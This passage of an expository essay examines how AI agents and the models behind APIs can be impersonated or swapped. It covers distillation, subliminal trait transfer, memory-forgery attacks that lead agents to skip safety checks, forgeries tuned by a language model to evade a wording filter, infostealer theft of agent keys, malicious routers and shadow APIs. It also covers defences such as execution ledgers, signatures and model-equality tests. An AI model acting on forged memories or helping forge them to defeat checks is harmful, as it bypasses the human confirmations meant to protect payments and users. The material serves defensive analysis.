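Block also considered the objection that recordings from before this year could not deal with the latest news. He replied that the programmers could simulate a Robinson Crusoe who had heard nothing for 25 years. That reply suits a purchasing agent poorly, because the agent should know what it ordered yesterday. McDermott pointed out that the judges must also be unable to compare their conversations, since the same table governs all of them. Two suppliers who ask the contractor's system the same question might receive the same old e-mail, though a genuine agent that uses templates could also repeat itself.

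### Models trained as imitations

Research on imitating commercial models first showed that a model can mislead people by copying another model's style without gaining its knowledge. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace, Charlie Snell and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the imitations' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But in targeted tests of tasks that the training data hardly covered, the imitations closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT.

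By 2025, such distillation could transfer much more ability. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. On graduate-level science questions, the scores were 71.5, 62.1 and 33.8. The larger copy came close to R1, though a difficult science question would still distinguish the two more often than a routine one.

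Two models with similar scores can give different answers. If each solves 22 of 30 problems but they fail on entirely different ones, they differ on 16 of the 30. To find out whether one model behaves like another, a verifier has to compare their answers question by question, as the statistical tests for telling models apart do.

The contractor also has less to work with than DeepSeek had. At 30 exchanges per working day, a year's log contains about 7,500, less than 1 per cent of the number of examples DeepSeek used. The logged e-mails contain only the agent's final wording, whereas DeepSeek's training examples included the reasoning behind the answers. He could probably reproduce the agent's tone and its usual concessions on price, but he would depend on his base model for everything else.

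An imitation can still pick up traits that nobody would find by reading the log. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the same base model on these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. If the contractor starts from the purchasing agent's own open-weight model, his imitation might pick up a preference that the system prompt gave the original, even if no e-mail mentions it.

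### Why a match with the record is weak evidence

Suppose the seal supplier suspects something and compares the contractor's system with its file of old e-mails. The system knows every past order and takes the same positions as before. The supplier concludes that it is dealing with the same agent. This inference has three premises:

1. The system's answers match everything on record.
2. A system that matches the record would also match the genuine agent on every other question.
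3. A system that always answers as the genuine agent would is the genuine agent.

The match itself may be real, but its value as evidence depends on how easily an impostor could achieve it:

odds after the check = odds before × P(match | genuine) / P(match | impostor).

Suppose the genuine agent would pass the comparison 95 per cent of the time, since it occasionally contradicts its own old e-mails. A stranger without the log would pass once in a thousand attempts, so a match multiplies the odds in favour of the genuine agent over a stranger by 950. The contractor, who has read the log, would pass 90 per cent of the time, so a match multiplies the odds in favour of the agent over him by only 1.06, which barely helps to tell them apart.

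An exact match with the logs can even be evidence against the system. If the genuine agent has a 30 per cent chance of repeating its old wording when someone asks an old question again, it will repeat all ten of ten answers word for word about six times in a million. A system that repeats all ten is much more likely to be quoting the logs.

A system that matches the genuine agent's recorded answers may still answer other questions differently, because infinitely many programs can agree on a finite record. New questions help if the supplier knows how the genuine agent would answer them. If the two systems agree on 300 randomly chosen new questions, the supplier can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree on fewer than 1 per cent of questions of that kind. But a system that behaves differently only on orders above 15,000 euros would pass if none of the 300 questions concerned such an order.

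Two systems can agree perfectly and still be different systems. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) adapts Block's machine into a robot that uses an enormous table of predictions to answer as a particular person called Val would. Val and the robot would still be separate, and a contract with one would not bind the other. Similarly, the contractor's copy might negotiate exactly as the pump maker's agent does, but the pump maker has not authorised the copy to buy anything. McDermott disputes Block's conclusion and argues that the table might be an optimised version of an intelligent program, with the same intelligence, but even then the table need not be Aunt Bertha.

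### A false past for the genuine agent

An attacker can also leave the agent in place and forge its records. The model receives its past as text, so it may treat a forged note as its own. Suppose someone falsely records in the purchasing agent's memory that a buyer has already confirmed the bearing supplier's new bank account. The next time the agent pays an invoice, it finds the entry, skips the confirmation and sends the money to the new account, even though nobody has given it a hostile instruction.

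*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) studies this attack under the name FARMA. The attacker can write to the agent's memory, for example through a compromised plug-in or a store shared by several users, but cannot change the model or its system prompt. The attacker first inserts notes that record a safety check as complete, then adds others that cite them as precedent. The added notes make the forgeries more likely to turn up in a memory search. They also defeat filters that look for unusual entries, because the forgeries become the majority. Without defences, the attack succeeded in up to 100 per cent of trials.

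Karamchandani and colleagues also proposed a defence, SENTINEL, with five layers of filters. The most important scores each entry for five signs of forgery in its wording and structure. In their tests, SENTINEL reduced the attack's success rate to as low as zero and rejected none of 326 genuine entries. They left open how well it would work against an attacker with full knowledge of the system.

Rahman and Kim (2026) tested such an attacker in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*. They used three tasks, each with a safety step the agent was supposed to perform: validating the source of a medical record, verifying a claim before answering a question, and asking the user to confirm a purchase. An attack counted as successful if the agent performed the step with a clean memory but skipped it with a forged one. They ran 20 trials for each combination of model, task and forgery type, which made 180 trials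 per model for the three types of obvious forgery and 300 for the five types of reworded forgery.

The obvious forgeries succeeded in all 180 trials on each model without a defence, and in none with Rahman and Kim's reproduction of the wording filter. The reworded ones produced a very different result:

| Model | No defence | Wording filter | Execution records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 295 of 300 | 300 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
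| GPT-4o-mini | 294 of 300 | 297 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 133 of 300 | 133 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

Rahman and Kim had a language model write the forgeries to check that they had not just chosen lucky phrases themselves. They gave the model the filter's list of suspicious signs and told it after each attempt whether the filter had caught the note or the agent had ignored it. The model's first note succeeded against both GPT models, and its fourth succeeded against Llama. The successful notes were ordinary English sentences that a genuine agent might write.

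This also explains why the filter blocked legitimate work. Rahman and Kim wrote genuine notes in three styles, and the filter rejected those that resembled an audit log. As a result, the agent missed 33 per cent of its legitimate chances to skip a step. In a smaller test on LangChain, a widely used agent framework, it missed 50 per cent. Karamchandani and colleagues found no false alarms, probably because they used different notes. An operator would need to test the filter on the agent's own notes to know which figure applies.

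Signing the memory entries did not help either, and the attack succeeded about as often as with no defence. The attacker works through a plug-in that has permission to write, so the forged entries receive valid signatures. A signature correctly identifies which component wrote an entry but doesn't show whether the entry is true.

### Records of what the agent did

Rahman and Kim's own defence ignores the wording of the memory. The trusted program that carries out the agent's actions keeps a separate ledger, and adds an entry only when a safety step has actually run. Each entry includes the code

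m_i = HMAC_k(a_i ‖ x_i ‖ s_i ‖ p_i),

where a_i is the action, x_i the object it concerned, s_i the step number and p_i the code of the previous entry. HMAC is a hash that also depends on a secret key k, so only someone with the key can compute it. The previous code links the entries into a chain, which makes later changes detectable.

When the agent proposes to skip a safety step, the program searches the chain for a record of that step for that object. If it finds one, the agent may continue. Otherwise the program carries out the step. In the pump maker's case, the forged note about the bank account would have no matching entry, so the program would ask a buyer to confirm the account.

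The zeros in the table follow largely from this design, since the program never allows a skip without a record. A program that never skipped a safety step would also have stopped all the attacks. The ledger stopped them without blocking any skip that a genuine record supported, which is the more useful finding. The check took about 1.5 milliseconds with 1,000 entries in the ledger, compared with 1.2 seconds for a call to the model.

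Rahman and Kim also attacked the ledger directly. They inserted an entry without the key, relied on a genuine entry for a different object, and described the source as exempt from validation. All three attempts failed. The first two succeeded against a simplified ledger that recorded only whether the step had ever run, so both the key and the object's name are necessary.

The ledger protects only the decisions that the operator connects to it, so it will not stop a forged note from leading the agent to take some other harmful action. Old entries also remain valid unless they are set to expire. A buyer's confirmation from January with no expiry date would still permit a payment in October, after the supplier had changed its account again, unless the entry named the account number.

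Rahman and Kim's claim that stronger models are more vulnerable needs more evidence. They argue that GPT-4o acted on the reworded hints more often than Llama-3.1-8B because it understood them better. That may be right, but they compared only three models from 2024, two of them from the same company, so differences in training could also explain the gap. The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, although its code is public.

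### Theft of memories and keys

The contractor got his log through his job, but an agent's files can also be stolen. In February 2026, the security company Hudson Rock reported that malware had copied the files of a working agent from a victim's computer. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that stores its settings and memory on the user's own machine. The malware was an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and other valuable files and sends them to a criminal. It had no function specific to AI agents and copied the OpenClaw folder as part of a broad search for files. Hudson Rock's technology chief thought it was probably a variant of Vidar, which criminals have used since 2018, according to The Hacker News' *Infostealer Steals OpenClaw AI Agent Configuration Files and Gateway Tokens* (2026).

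The stolen files would allow several kinds of impersonation. A thief could use the access token in one file to pose as the user's program to the agent's gateway, or to connect to the agent itself if its network port was open. Another file contained the device's private key, which a thief could use to sign messages as that device. The folder also held the agent's instructions and memory files. Hudson Rock expected the memory to include daily logs, private messages and calendar entries, which another model would need to continue the agent's conversations convincingly.

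Hudson Rock did not report that anyone had used the files in this way. It sells services against infostealers, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them. But other reports from 2026 confirm that criminals want access to AI accounts. *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (Arntz, 2026) relays a warning from Anthropic about stolen session cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in. The thieves used them to consume the victims' paid usage. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports an October warning from the security company Symantec that the Aoki infostealer could take keys and tokens from several AI coding assistants. These thefts give criminals access to AI services, but so far there is little public evidence that the criminals go on to imitate a particular agent.

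Tests of an agent's behaviour may not cover data theft from its host computer. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports critical weaknesses in how OpenClaw handles prompts, tools and memory, but its benchmark excludes attacks on the host. An agent could resist every hostile message in such a test and still have its memory and keys stolen by an infostealer.

### Secret phrases and keys

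A secret phrase is weak protection for an agent because it is easily exposed. If the pump maker put one in the system prompt and told its suppliers to expect it in every order, the first order would reveal it to anyone who could read the e-mail. The phrase would also remain in the logs, the backups and the contractor's copy. An attacker might also trick the model into revealing it, because text in a model's input can end up in its output.

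A signature avoids this problem because the private key never appears in a message. With a thousand signed e-mails, the contractor could replay old orders but not sign a new one. The pump maker can still use signatures to distinguish its agent from an imitation, even if the contractor has its entire log.

The harness could also keep the phrase secret by sending only an HMAC of the supplier's nonce, with the phrase as the key. But people tend to choose easily guessed phrases. Two words from a list of 10,000 give 100 million combinations, and an attacker who has recorded one nonce and its answer can try them all on an ordinary computer within minutes. A random 128-bit key has far too many possible values for this, so the pump maker could replace the phrase with such a key and keep the key out of the prompt.

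The signing key must be kept where someone who steals the log can't reach it. In the OpenClaw case, the same theft took both. A thief with both can sign new messages and fill them with accurate details, so neither a signature check nor questions about past orders will expose the fraud. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim's Digital Life*, security specialists had already raised concerns that OpenClaw stores secrets in plain text.

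Keeping the key in a separate signing service or a hardware chip that never releases it limits the damage. Malware on the agent's computer may still be able to request signatures, but only until the owner removes it. A copied key works until every supplier rejects it.

Suppliers also need the correct public key. The seal supplier in the earlier example has never checked signatures, so the contractor could send it his own public key, and his signatures would then pass its checks. The supplier should get the key through a channel the contractor does not control, for example by calling a phone number it already has for the pump maker.

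### Authenticating messages between agents

Agents often send messages through other companies' servers, which can also allow impersonation. TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections, protects a message between two computers. When the purchasing agent writes to a supplier's agent through a broker, its encrypted connection ends at the broker, which reads the text and opens a new connection to the supplier. A dishonest broker could raise the quantity from 400 to 4,000 without breaking the encryption on either connection.

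Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, explain that an ordinary hash would not help because the broker can change the message and compute a new hash without knowing any secret. An HMAC would prevent this if only the two agents had the key. However, each pair of agents would need a separate key, so 20 agents would need 190 keys. An HMAC also cannot prove to an arbitrator who wrote the message, since either agent could have produced the HMAC. With signatures, 20 agents need only 20 key pairs, and anyone with the public key can check the author.

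Lun and colleagues consider private keys a burden to manage, especially in agent software that tends to leak its context. Their system, MIRROR, avoids private keys by sending the same message over several routes. With five routes, three carry the full text and its hash, and two carry only the hash. The receiver accepts a text if at least three routes deliver its hash. An attacker who controls two routes therefore cannot change or block the message.

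In tests by Lun and colleagues, an attacker in the middle corrupted every coding task in one undefended framework. With MIRROR, no attack succeeded as long as the attacker controlled fewer than half the routes. They acknowledge that this follows from the majority rule. They ran all the routes on one backend, so the tests did not show whether supposedly independent routes would remain independent in practice. If one company operates three of the five routes, it can change any message.

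MIRROR also assumes that the sender is honest. If the contractor writes an order with his own model and sends it over five honest routes, all five will deliver the same text. The supplier can be confident that nobody altered the order on the way, but it still needs a signature made with the pump maker's key to know that the contractor did not write it.

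## Replacing the model behind an unchanged interface

A signature made with the pump maker's key exposes the contractor, but not a reseller that sends the pump maker's requests to a cheaper model. Only the reseller can see directly that the model has changed.

### What the seller promised

Sellers describe their models in more or less detail, so the same change can break one contract and respect another. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026), a paper on detecting swapped models, suggests a way to define this. Honest hosts of one model differ in how randomly they let it choose its words, how strongly they discourage repetition and which default system prompt they add, and they rarely document these choices. The paper therefore describes honesty as a set C of permitted configurations. A service keeps its promise if

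c ∈ C,

where c is the configuration that produced the answer, including the weights, their precision, the system prompt and the settings. Substitution means that somebody puts a configuration outside C into service while the customer still expects one from inside it. If the seller announces a change and the customer accepts it, C becomes larger. A fault can also take a service outside C, and the customer then receives worse answers than promised, but nobody has chosen a replacement.

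What C contains depends on the wording of the promise:

- A model name, such as GPT-5, permits every version that the provider sells under that name.
- A pinned version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, permits only the release with that date.
- An output distribution permits any system whose answers stay close enough to the promised model's, for example within a total variation distance ε on every input.
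- Exact weights permit only files with a certain hash, but leave the system prompt and the settings open.

A seller can keep a promise about the output distribution and still swap the model for some requests. Suppose the promised model has the distribution P, and the reseller sends a fraction ρ of the requests to another model with the distribution Q. The customer then receives answers from the mixture (1 − ρ)P + ρQ, and its distance from the promised distribution is

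TV(P, (1 − ρ)P + ρQ) = ρ · TV(P, Q).

In the earlier example, the distance between the promised model and its replacement was 0.06. If the reseller sends only one request in ten to the replacement, the distance falls to 0.006, which a contract that allows 0.01 would permit. If the contract instead measured distance over the full text of the e-mails, TV(P, Q) would be close to 1, because two models rarely write the same e-mail word for word. The mixture would then be about 0.1 from the promised model, which is above the limit.

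| Change | Promise it breaks | Who can make it | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | Exact weights; output distribution if the answers shift too far | Whoever hosts the model | Cheaper hardware |
| Fine-tuned variant | Exact weights and pinned version; usually output distribution | Provider; host of an open-weight model; intruder on the host | Better answers, or hidden behaviour |
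| Changed system prompt | Output distribution | Provider, reseller, gateway operator, intruder | Safety rules, adaptation to a product, manipulation |
| Declared fallback model | None, if the agreed condition has occurred | Provider, reseller, gateway operator | Preventing misuse, avoiding outages |
| Undeclared routing to another model | Name, version and weights; usually output distribution | Provider, reseller, gateway operator, intruder | Lower costs |
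| Security patch | None if it changes only the surrounding software; version and weights if it retrains the model | Provider or host | Closing a weakness |

Quantised copies and added system prompts are common among openly advertised services. *API-TAIL* tested 36 OpenRouter endpoints for two open-weight models and classed 26 as plain and 10 as special. The special ones used weights quantised to about 4 bits, stated that they added their own system prompt, or ignored the customer's temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are. These practices are not dishonest if the host promised only a model name.

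A system prompt can change a model's answers a great deal without changing its weights. In an early trial reported in *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took an instruction about refusals out of their requests to Claude Opus 5, and its score rose from 6 to 20 correct answers out of 40. They did not isolate the instruction as the cause. Still, the result suggests that a promise to supply a certain model guarantees the pump maker little if the reseller may add any instructions it likes.

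Whether a model can keep its name after fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, depends on who does the fine-tuning. A provider that fine-tunes its own model and sells it under the old name keeps a promise to supply a model of that name, but breaks a promise to supply a particular version. A hosting firm that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model and sells it under the original name breaks both promises.

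A reseller's promise of "GPT-5, or a smaller model during an outage" is clear only if the customer can find out when there was an outage. Otherwise, the reseller could explain any answer from the smaller model as a fallback.

A security patch can conflict with a customer's wish for an unchanged model. The pump maker may have pinned a version so that its agent negotiates the same way every month, but it also wants protection if someone discovers a phrase that makes the model reveal the agent's spending limit. A provider that retrains the model to resist the phrase can meet both needs by releasing the retrained model under a new version number and telling customers when it will withdraw the old one.

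### The companies between the customer and the model

Many agents reach their model through an API router or gateway, a server that offers several providers' models at one address. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the router checks the customer's credentials, picks a provider account from a pool, attaches that account's credentials and forwards the request. It then returns the answer and records the number of tokens.

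Customers have good reasons to use a third-party API router. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists key management, lower costs, fallback during outages and a single format for different models. But a router that hides the differences between models for the customer's convenience can just as easily hide the replacement of one model with another.

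A reseller that charges a fixed price per token profits by substituting a cheaper model. If the replacement costs a fifth as much and handles a quarter of the requests, the reseller's own bill falls by 20 per cent, while three-quarters of the answers still come from the promised model.

An intruder who takes over a router can do anything its operator can, but is more likely to attempt theft or manipulation than to save the operator money. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) cites an attack on LiteLLM, a program that many routers use, in which malicious code in the software package caused the harm. An operator could install such a package without knowing about the malicious code.

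### Shadow APIs in research papers

The most detailed evidence of substitution concerns resellers that *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls shadow APIs. These services disclose very little about themselves and do not document where they send requests. They sell access to well-known models through their own accounts and serve customers in countries that the official providers exclude. OpenRouter discloses its routing, so it is not a shadow API.

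Zhang and colleagues examined 2,113 papers with public code that two large conferences accepted in 2024. They found that 92 used a language model through an API, and 21 of these called a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the addresses of these APIs and found more papers and services, bringing the total to 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services. Zhang and colleagues do not accuse the researchers who used the services of misconduct, since official access is expensive and unavailable in some countries, including China.

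Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models on each of three popular services, labelled A, E and H. They first used a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to set questions with those of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 resembled a different model from the one advertised. Another three resembled the right model, but their answers were more than 1.25 times as far from the reference answers as the official service's were.

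| Advertised model | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Match | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Match |
| GPT-5-mini | Match, but distant | Match | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Match |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Match, but distant | Match | Match |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Match | Match | Match |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Match, but distant | Gemma-2-9B |
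| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Match | DeepSeek-Chat |

False alarms are unlikely to explain all 11 failures. When Zhang and colleagues tried the test on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest cases. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average. But their trial covered only three advertised models and left out the small GPT models, which the test might confuse with larger GPT models.

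Four of the 11 mismatches point to a larger or newer model than the one advertised, so not every mismatch looks like an attempt to save money. Service A charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it could probably have afforded to supply the newer version. DeepSeek-V3-0324 also appears to be an older release from the line that DeepSeek sells as DeepSeek-Chat. A service that supplied it would break a promise to provide the current version, but perhaps not a promise to provide DeepSeek-Chat.

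The GPT-5 result at services A and E is harder to interpret. GLM-4-9B is a small open model that would probably fail badly on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, yet the two services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. A stronger model missing from the reference database could explain both results, as could a mixture of GPT-5 and a cheaper model.

The evidence for a cheap replacement is stronger for GPT-4o-mini at service H. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B separately, and it scored 42.9 per cent on graduate-level science questions, close to the official GPT-4o-mini's 44.6. A customer who compared the two only on those questions would hardly have noticed the difference, but on AIME 2025 Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3 per cent and the official GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4.

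The largest drop in accuracy occurred where the fingerprints matched. On MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent correctly, while the three shadow services averaged about 37 per cent. On a legal benchmark, they scored 40 to 43 points lower than the official model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services used the genuine model but switched off or shortened its reasoning to save money. Running the official model with those settings would test this. The three services also agreed with the official answers on nearly the same share of the medical questions, between 49.57 and 49.65 per cent. They may have had a common supplier, but the scores alone are not enough to establish that.

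Safety research can go wrong in the same way. With one method of disguising harmful requests, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 out of 1 for harmfulness, while the shadow services scored about 0.67. A researcher who used a shadow service would have reported that Google's model was safer than it was.

Zhang and colleagues use "divergence" for a difference in accuracy, speed or safety, which shows that the service does not reproduce the official one but leaves the cause open. They report "evidence of substitution" only if the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and that match is probabilistic. If the seller also advertises the endpoint under a different name, they call this a "deceptive model claim". The term describes the mismatch between the advertisement and the evidence, not the operator's intent, since the operator's own supplier may have deceived it.

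A service that passes a check may change its supplier the next day, so Zhang and colleagues warn that a pass in one period does not establish that later requests will reach the same model. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the paper was finished.

### Commercial gateways and low-price resellers

Services with a more conventional business model also show large differences. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways. They trained a program on answers from 24 models on their official services, then used it to classify 275 answers per model from each gateway. It correctly identified 97 per cent of the official GPT-5 answers. For the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the figures were 97, 95, 94, 92, 89, 71, 48, 35 and 13 per cent.

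If the program never misidentified another model as GPT-5, the last of these gateways would have sent only about one request in seven to GPT-5. But the program's results also depend on the length, layout and correctness of the answers, which an added system prompt or a length limit would change. The low scores therefore show that something differed from the official service, and substitution is only one possible explanation. Lin and colleagues found no disclosure of such practices in the gateways' documentation or policies.

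A gateway can also keep the same model but pass on only part of the conversation history (h in the earlier formula). Lin and colleagues told GPT-4o a name and a user's preference at the start of a 25-turn conversation, changed the preference halfway through, and asked about both at the end. The official service answered correctly in all five runs, but one gateway did so in only two, either because it had dropped earlier messages or because it used a weaker model.

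Wu and colleagues tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it could answer but cheaper models tended to miss. They asked each question five times and compared the results with fresh answers from the official service. Seven of the ten low-price resellers differed noticeably from the official service on at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so the link with price is plausible but not established. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and accuracy, but they tested only 24 endpoints at three services and could easily have missed one.

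Some of the differences were too large to be chance. One reseller's Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 41 per cent of the questions, while the official one correctly answered all of them, and the gap was almost the same when Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Of 35 combinations of reseller and model, nine differed noticeably from the official model in both rounds, five only in the first and two only in the second.

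One reseller that charged the official price matched GPT-6 Astra in the first round but fell 25 points behind in the second. Its service sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and at other times answered the same question correctly. This inconsistency is strong circumstantial evidence that some requests went to a different model with older knowledge, though it doesn't identify that model.

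Other resellers appear to have added instructions. Three reported about 4,400 input tokens for a question that the official service counted as 36. Either a long system prompt or false accounting would explain the difference. Another reseller typically reported about 59,500 extra tokens, and its answers resembled those of a coding assistant. Wu and colleagues stress that a reseller may have disclosed such additions or agreed a fallback with its customers, which would make them part of the service.

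A small difference does not rule out substitution. Wu and colleagues tried their test on official answers mixed with answers from cheaper models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied a quarter of the answers, the test detected the substitution every time. When GPT-6 Luna replaced a quarter of the answers from GPT-6 Astra, a more expensive model in the same family, the test detected it in only 4 per cent of cases. A reseller could therefore save a substantial amount of money and still pass the test.

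### Routers that alter genuine answers

A dishonest router can also use the promised model and then change its answers, which a test of the model's identity might not detect. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) examined 28 paid and 400 free routers and found that one paid and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Two routers did so only under certain conditions, so a short test could have missed them. Seventeen used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait.

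Liu and colleagues also showed that poorly secured routers can expose their customers. They set up decoy routers with weak security, and other people sent two billion billed tokens through them. The traffic included 99 credentials from 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running without asking its user for approval, so an altered command could have taken effect immediately.

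These numbers come from the cheap end of the market. Crosley points out in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* that most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and that the study left out services for large companies. The study also counted a router as malicious only if it rewrote the model's request to use a tool into a command or software package under the attacker's control. A router that only changed the bank account number in one of the purchasing agent's e-mails would not have counted.

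### Rerouting and faults at the providers

The clearest confirmed case of a provider answering with a different model comes from OpenAI. Its documentation page *Cyber Safety* states that Codex may send requests to GPT-5.2 if automated filters flag them as possible cyberattacks. According to the forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a customer who had selected GPT-5.3-Codex noticed on 12 February 2026 that Codex had become slower and seemed different. The log listed a version of GPT-5.2 as the model that had replied.

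Here the model field was accurate, because OpenAI had filled it in and no reseller had changed it. OpenAI also acknowledged the rerouting, and *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on its developer forum, quotes its plan to notify affected users. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex displayed such a notice by April, that ordinary programming work often triggered the filters, and that repeated alarms could lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests.

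The notice makes this a declared fallback. Without it, customers could learn from the documentation that their requests might be rerouted, but they had to read the logs to find out whether they had been. For programs that call the model directly, OpenAI announced that it would instead respond to suspicious traffic by withdrawing access and returning an error. An error is inconvenient, but the pump maker would know that the promised model had not answered.

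Intermediaries may reroute requests to keep a service running. On 20 July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced on its status page that the supplier of GPT-5.3-Codex was returning errors and that GitHub was automatically rerouting traffic. A company that switches to another host of the same model still provides the model it promised, but it needs the customer's agreement to switch to a different model. A notice on a status page may not reach everyone who relies on the answers.

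*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes an intermittent decline in the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025 to three bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the bugs sent requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in answers, and tended to select poorer output. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice them.

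Many users had suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. In a statement reproduced in Willison's blog post *Anthropic*, the company denied this and said it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Its detailed technical account makes the denial credible, but customers had no way to check it. *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*, a news summary, reports that the routing error affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August. A customer who tested the service during that hour would have seen mostly normal answers and some unusual ones, much as if a reseller had swapped the model for one request in six.

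## Challenge-response tests of which model is answering

A customer who can't see the server can send it questions and compare the answers with those of the promised model. This is a challenge-response check, like asking for a signature over a nonce, but a model's answers vary at random, so the customer has to judge from a sample of them and accept a greater risk of being wrong.

### The hypothesis and the reference model

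For a question x, let P(y|x) be the probability that the promised model gives the answer y, and Q(y|x) the probability that the service gives it. The test starts from the hypothesis that the two are the same:

H₀: Q(·|x) = P(·|x) for every question x.

The verifier collects N answers, computes from them a number that tends to be larger the more P and Q differ, and rejects H₀ if the number exceeds a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the probability of rejecting H₀ when it is true, and testers usually set it at 5 per cent. The power is the probability of rejecting H₀ when the service does answer differently.

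A rejection is weak evidence if few resellers cheat. Suppose one in 20 does, and the pump maker tests many resellers with a power of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Slightly more than half of the resellers it flags will be honest. A second round with new questions would clear most of the honest ones. A pass can also mislead, because N may have been too small.

To know P, the verifier needs a reference model, a trusted copy of the promised model that it can query. For an open-weight model, the pump maker can download the weights and run them on its own or rented hardware. For a closed model, only the provider has the weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the provider's official service as the reference. The pump maker could check a reseller this way, but not the provider itself, because the service being tested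 and the reference would be the same.

Even a genuine copy may not answer exactly as the reference does. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a different batch size (the number of requests a server processes together), number of graphics chips or chip version can significantly change a model's responses. Small rounding differences in the first few tokens can lead a reasoning model down another line of thought. Honest hosts also choose their own settings, so a fair test has to allow for the whole set C of permitted configurations:

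H₀: there is a configuration c in C for which Q = P_c.

Statisticians call this a composite null hypothesis. The verifier has to set the threshold high enough for every configuration in C, and a higher threshold lets more substitutions through.

### Asking the model who it is

The simplest challenge is a single request asking the model its name. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that such questions do not reveal a change of size, version or precision. A quantised copy has learned the same name as the original. A reseller can also put any name in the system prompt, and a model trained on another model's outputs may have picked up that model's name along with its style.

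LLMmap, which Dario Pasquini, Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese presented at USENIX Security in 2025, identifies a model by how it answers rather than by its stated identity. It sends eight crafted queries, including questions about the model itself, requests meant to trigger a refusal, and malformed input, because models differ in how they refuse and how they respond to nonsense. A program trained on the answers of known models, collected under various system prompts and settings, then finds the closest match. LLMmap identified 42 model versions with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The shadow API audit used a fingerprint test of this kind.

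Eight queries are enough because LLMmap looks for large differences between models. A useful fingerprint has to stay the same when a host changes the system prompt or the temperature, so it will often stay the same when the host quantises the model too. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that fingerprinting therefore has nearly the opposite aim from checking a seller's promise. The pump maker could use LLMmap to detect that a reseller has replaced one company's model with another's, but it needs a test that compares distributions to detect 4-bit weights in place of 16-bit ones.

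### Comparing two samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, treats the problem as a comparison of two samples, one from the service and one from the reference model. The test needs only the text of the answers. It measures the gap between the distributions by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which depends on a function k that scores how similar two answers are:

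MMD²(P, Q) = E k(y, y′) + E k(z, z′) − 2 E k(y, z).

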